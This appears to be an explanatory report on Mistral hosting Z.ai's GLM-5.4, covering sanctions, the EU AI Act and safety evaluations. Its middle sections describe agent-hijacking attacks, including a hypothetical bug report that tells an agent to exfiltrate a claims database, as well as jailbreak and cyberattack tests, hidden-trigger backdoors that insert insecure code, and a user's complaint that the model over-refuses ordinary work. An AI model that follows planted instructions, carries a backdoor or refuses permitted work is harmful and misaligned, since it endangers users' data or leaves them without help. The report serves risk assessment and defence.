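European regulators have previously treated a Chinese company's service differently from its weights. In January 2025 the Italian data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, but other companies went on hosting DeepSeek's models. A similar order against Z.ai's own service would not necessarily affect Mistral.

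### Whether Mistral can keep serving the model

Z.ai can't change the terms it has already granted for GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* lists this among the benefits of open weights, describing a model already in use as a dependable base that its maker "can't change or deprecate".

But only those who have the weights get this benefit. Mistral could have offered GLM-5.2 to new projects indefinitely and chose to stop after seven weeks.

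The future availability and price of GLM-5.4 on Mistral Cloud are less certain because the model has no published licence. Mistral presumably relies on a private agreement that might let Z.ai end the arrangement or change the price. A company that plans to depend on the model should ask Mistral whether Z.ai can do either and how much notice customers would get.

Even a permanent right to the weights doesn't include improvements. If Z.ai stopped cooperating, Mistral would have to fix faults in GLM-5.4 itself. It has the expertise, but would have little reason to spend much on a competitor's ageing model when it could move customers to its own.

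### What the US Entity List prohibits

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department added ten Zhipu companies to its Entity List, so suppliers need a licence to provide them with certain goods, software and technology. According to the rule in the Federal Register (2025), these companies advance China's military modernisation through AI research. Licence applications face a "presumption of denial", meaning the department will normally refuse them. Zhipu said at the time that the decision had no factual basis.

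The Entity List restricts what others send to Zhipu, so Mistral can still use Zhipu's models. Mistral can also pay Zhipu, because the list doesn't freeze assets or ban payments as financial sanctions can. But it would need a licence to send Zhipu one of its Nvidia servers, since American export rules still apply to American goods after they reach France. It would also need one to share controlled American technical information, which could come up if engineers from both companies worked together to make GLM-5.4 run faster. Published information, such as most open-source code, is generally exempt.

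MLex's *Addition of China's Zhipu to US entity list to hit international cooperation* (2025) predicted that the entity listing would hurt business confidence and cooperation abroad. The listing may have done so in some cases, but it didn't stop Amazon, an American company with much more to lose than Mistral, from hosting GLM-5.3 and sharing revenue with Z.ai.

Mistral's dependence on Nvidia's chips is the larger American risk. GLM-5.3 can also run on Huawei's Ascend chips, as noze's *GLM-5.3* notes, but these are a poor alternative for a European host because the Commerce Department warned in May 2025 that using them anywhere could violate US export rules.

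Washington could also put political pressure on European countries. Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026) cited a Reuters report that the White House was drafting plans to make countries pick a side in the AI competition with China. The report was about governments and did not mention companies that host Chinese models. If the policy were extended to those companies, restricting their access to chips would be an obvious way to enforce it.

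### Hijacking and misuse tests on GLM-5.2

The most detailed public safety tests of a GLM model are in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of the US Commerce Department that tests AI models. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers without additional filters, as a company hosting the model for itself might do. CAISI is unlikely to have been biased in Z.ai's favour, since the Commerce Department also put Zhipu on the Entity List.

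CAISI tested GLM-5.2 for agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. It gave the model a simulated office with emails, calendar entries and documents. For each combination of four attacker goals and three hiding places, CAISI used trial cases to pick the most effective of 31 published attacks. None of the selected attacks succeeded in the final test.

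CAISI then used an automated system to devise new attacks, but only for one goal and one place to hide them. GLM-5.2 appeared to withstand more attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones.

An agent can still leak personal data when its model is hosted in Europe. Suppose someone sends the insurer a bug report with a hidden instruction to upload the claims database to an outside address. If the agent follows it, the agent uses the insurer's access rights to send the data out of the insurer's systems, even though Mistral processed every token in Europe. The insurer can reduce the risk by limiting which files the agent can read and which addresses it can contact.

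The results on misuse were mixed. CAISI wrote 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, each with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose, and GLM-5.2 refused most of them. It still refused most of them when CAISI added the most effective of 30 published jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed.

But GLM-5.2 didn't refuse any of ten longer tasks that asked it to turn known software flaws into working attacks. These tasks had no openly malicious purpose, and a security researcher might have good reasons to set them. GLM-5.2 also answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models, though fewer than the other Chinese models.

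GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cybersecurity and dual-use biology tasks in a test by SaferAI, a nonprofit organisation, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the cybersecurity test with it. GLM-5.2 probably reacts to obvious signs of bad intent, which an attacker can leave out. CAISI's 30 requests contained such signs and SaferAI's tasks may not have, which would explain why the two tests seem to disagree.

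The UK AISI's results also suggest this. AISI gave the models 70 cybersecurity tasks, with five attempts at each, and reported that safeguards barely hindered them. It names only DeepSeek V4-Pro as refusing some tasks, and a few repeat attempts overcame those refusals.

Weak safeguards can do more harm when the model is more skilled. In a simulated attack on a company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 completed 11 of 32 steps on average. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reached step 17 and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attack either. The simulation had no active defenders, so a real network would be harder to attack.

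### How far the results apply to GLM-5.4

Z.ai has changed the model twice since those tests. GLM-5.3 is much better than GLM-5.2 at exploiting software flaws, so the same weaknesses in its safeguards would matter more. According to eWeek, Z.ai wrote on X that it had added safeguards to reject malicious requests while still allowing defensive testing. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, said Z.ai was, to his knowledge, the first Chinese lab to publicly give safety as its reason for delaying the release of a model's weights.

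At least one user thinks Z.ai went too far with the new refusals. In a post titled *Safety Maxxed to oblivion* on the model's Hugging Face page, GrizzlyBear5678 complained of sometimes being unable to get anything done. One complaint doesn't show how common the problem is, but it suggests that the refusals affect ordinary work as well as attacks.

No one seems to have independently tested GLM-5.4's safeguards. Z.ai did new training on the GLM-5 base model, and this kind of training largely determines what a model refuses, so GLM-5.4 could be safer or less safe than GLM-5.2. GLM-5.4 also accepts images, which gives attackers a new place to hide instructions, such as small print in a screenshot. CAISI's hijacking tests didn't cover this.

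Chinese institutions test these models too. CAICT, a research institute under China's industry ministry, published results for 15 Chinese models in July 2025, including four from Zhipu. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that CAICT rated one model's risk as controllable, three as low and nine as medium, which leaves two for other ratings. Most of CAICT's reported results are anonymised, so they reveal little about GLM, and the models are now several generations old.

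### Political censorship

China requires public AI services to restrict content that threatens state power, national unity or social stability. If the Chinese company applies these restrictions only through filters in its own service, they will not apply when another company hosts the model. Restrictions learned in training remain in the weights, so a European customer will want to know whether the model has any.

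The most careful recent experiment did not include a GLM model. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, tested ten models, including Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6. They wrote requests on 18 topics, all for lawful and nonviolent political activity. Each topic had versions for and against the government, with and without organising other people, and set in China, a foreign democracy or an invented place:

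18 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 216 requests.

The requests differed only in the city names and the word for the government, so one about Beijing and Shanghai, for example, became one about Washington and Atlanta. The Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse the version about China. Requests to mobilise people also led to more refusals than requests that only expressed an opinion, even when the activity was peaceful and supported the government. Researchers have found a similar pattern in censorship on Chinese social media, where posts that could mobilise people are more likely to be removed than posts that only criticise.

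The comparison between countries was less clear, because whether Chinese models refused more political requests overall depended on which models Liu and colleagues included. The strictest models were also not the hardest to bypass by rewording a request.

More direct evidence about the weights comes from DeepSeek-R1, an older model. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) notes that *R1dacted* (Naseh et al., 2025) found censorship in the downloaded model itself, not just in DeepSeek's online service. According to *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), the behaviour persisted across languages and carried over to smaller models trained on R1's output. If GLM-5.4 has learned similar restrictions, they will also affect people who use it on Mistral Cloud.

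*How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* describes models that accept images and reframe a sensitive subject instead of refusing to discuss it. Reframing is harder to notice than a refusal because a reader may take the answer for a neutral description. The paper also cites research that found signs of Chinese censorship in Western models' answers.

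Little of this matters for repairing software, but it could matter a great deal to a newspaper that has GLM-5.4 summarise reports about Taiwan, or to a human rights group that uses it to build a campaign website. Either could run a similar test. At Mistral's list price, 216 requests with 2,000 output tokens each would cost about $2. Sending the same requests to Z.ai would help show whether its own service adds further restrictions.

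A host could also try to train the restrictions out. The American company Perplexity did this with DeepSeek-R1 in February 2025 and published the result as R1 1776. Mistral has not announced any such training for GLM-5.4.

### Insecure code and hidden triggers

A coding model could do more damage by writing subtly unsafe code than by refusing to write any. There appear to be no published tests of whether GLM-5.4 does this, but an experiment with DeepSeek-R1 shows what to look for.

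In November 2025 the American security company CrowdStrike reported that R1 wrote code with serious security flaws in 19% of cases when the prompt had no political context. The rate rose to 27.2% when the prompt mentioned that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, though the location was irrelevant to the programming. CrowdStrike had run the weights itself, so a filter on DeepSeek's servers couldn't have caused the difference.

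CrowdStrike did not conclude that DeepSeek had done this on purpose. It suggested that training the model to follow the government's line might have taught it to associate certain words with worse behaviour in general. The effect could differ in another model or be absent. R1 was also nearly two years old when Mistral launched GLM-5.4.

A developer could also deliberately train a model to behave differently when a hidden trigger appears in the prompt. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived the usual safety training. This shows that someone with control over training could hide such a trigger, but it isn't evidence that Z.ai has done so.

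Ordinary tests are unlikely to find a trigger because it may depend on a phrase that the testers never use. Open weights help somewhat, since researchers can examine the model's internal activity as well as its answers, but no known method can prove that a model of this size has no trigger. The sensible precautions are the same as for code from an unfamiliar contractor. A company can scan the code for flaws, have a person review sensitive parts and keep the agent away from passwords it doesn't need. These measures also protect against accidental errors, which are much more common.

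CAISI has tested DeepSeek's models for other problems, and in 2025 its parent agency, NIST, reported shortcomings in security and censorship. In CAISI's hijacking tests, agents based on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model at the time, were on average 12 times as likely as American ones to follow malicious instructions. The Commerce Secretary took the results as proof that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". GLM-5.2 did much better on hijacking a year later, so such conclusions should not cover all Chinese models.

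### Safeguards on Mistral's version

When Mistral hosts GLM-5.4, it gets Z.ai's refusal training with the weights, but not the filters and account checks on Z.ai's servers. It is unclear how much filtering or account checking Mistral adds. It served GLM-5.2 unmodified but may still have filtered requests. The GLM-5.4 announcement lists zero data retention, European endpoints and priority throughput as controls, but no content filter. Mistral's general usage policy forbids illegal uses of its services and presumably applies to GLM-5.4.

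Zero data retention protects a bank's data best, but it also leaves Mistral least able to notice misuse, because it turns off the company's abuse monitoring. Mistral's approval process for zero data retention may partly make up for this, because it gives the company a chance to find out who the customer is.

Customers can add their own checks. Mistral sells a moderation service that sorts text from any model into categories such as violence or dangerous and criminal content. A company that offers GLM-5.4 to the public could send each question and answer through it. This adds cost and delay, and it may block legitimate security work, as commercial models did when Hugging Face tried them.

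If Mistral adds no filter, CAISI's setup is a better guide to Mistral's service than tests of Z.ai's API would be. CAISI warns that tests of hosted versions might give different results. Results would probably differ most on requests that a filter can easily recognise.

It is also unclear whether Mistral's copy includes all the hardening that Z.ai planned before publishing the weights. If Z.ai later publishes a safer version, Mistral will have to replace its copy, and customers may not notice the change. Customers could ask Mistral to announce replacements, since a new version might also behave differently in their software.

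### Who is responsible under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act puts most duties for a general-purpose model on its provider, the company that develops the model and places it on the European market under its own name. For GLM-5.4, that is almost certainly Z.ai, which developed the model, supplies it to customers and hosting companies in Europe, and chose the name Mistral sells it under. The Act's rules for importers and distributors apply to finished AI systems rather than models, so Mistral has few duties for GLM-5.4 as long as it only hosts it.

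Mistral could become a provider by changing the model enough. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 suggest drawing the line at one third of the computation used to train the original. A common estimate is six operations per active parameter and token, which gives for GLM-5

6 × 40 billion × 28.5 trillion ≈ 6.8 × 10²⁴ operations.

A third of this would be equivalent to training on 9.5 trillion tokens. Removing political restrictions takes a tiny fraction of that, so Mistral could probably do it without taking over Z.ai's duties.

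| Company | Main duties in this case |
|---|---|
| Z.ai, as provider of GLM-5.4 | Keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, follow a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training data and appoint a representative in the EU |
| Mistral, as host of GLM-5.4 | No provider duties unless it changes the model substantially |
| Mistral, as provider of its own models | Largely the same duties as Z.ai, but for those models |
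| A customer that builds a chatbot | Tell users that they are dealing with AI |

Models under a free and open-source licence are exempt from some of these duties. GLM-5.2 would probably qualify, but GLM-5.3 probably wouldn't because its licence requires very large hosts to get Z.ai's approval. GLM-5.4 can't qualify until Z.ai publishes its weights under a suitable licence.

The Act's strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". Their providers, including those of open-source models, must test them for serious dangers, reduce those dangers, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. GLM-5's original training comes to about two thirds of this. GLM-5.4 would cross the threshold if all later training, including reinforcement learning and the conversion to a loop, added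 46% to the original amount. That is possible, but Z.ai hasn't published the figures needed to check. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it is capable enough.

The Commission offers a voluntary Code of Practice that providers can use to show they comply. Mistral signed it in 2025, but its signature covers the models it provides and not GLM-5.4. Z.ai was not among the first signatories in August 2025, and it is unclear whether it has joined since. It signed separate voluntary safety commitments at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, under the name Zhipu. A provider that doesn't sign the Code must still comply with the law and show in some other way that it does.

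The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. Models already on the market then have until August 2027 to comply, but GLM-5.4 is too new to qualify for that extension. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules. It can demand documents, test a model and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. CAISI puts Z.ai's 2025 revenue at $105 million, and 3% of that is about $3 million, so the maximum fine for Z.ai would be €15 million.

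Collecting a fine from a company in Beijing could be difficult. The Commission can also order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model, and such an order would be easier to enforce with GLM-5.4 running on a French company's servers. Mistral's customers could then lose access because Z.ai had failed, for example, to publish its training-data summary.

Customers have their own duties if they use the model for purposes the Act classes as high-risk. These include setting prices for individual life or health insurance, but not repairing an insurer's software. The EU has moved to postpone most of these rules from August 2026 to December 2027. An insurer planning a high-risk system will need information about GLM-5.4 that only Z.ai has, so before starting it should find out whether Mistral can obtain that information.
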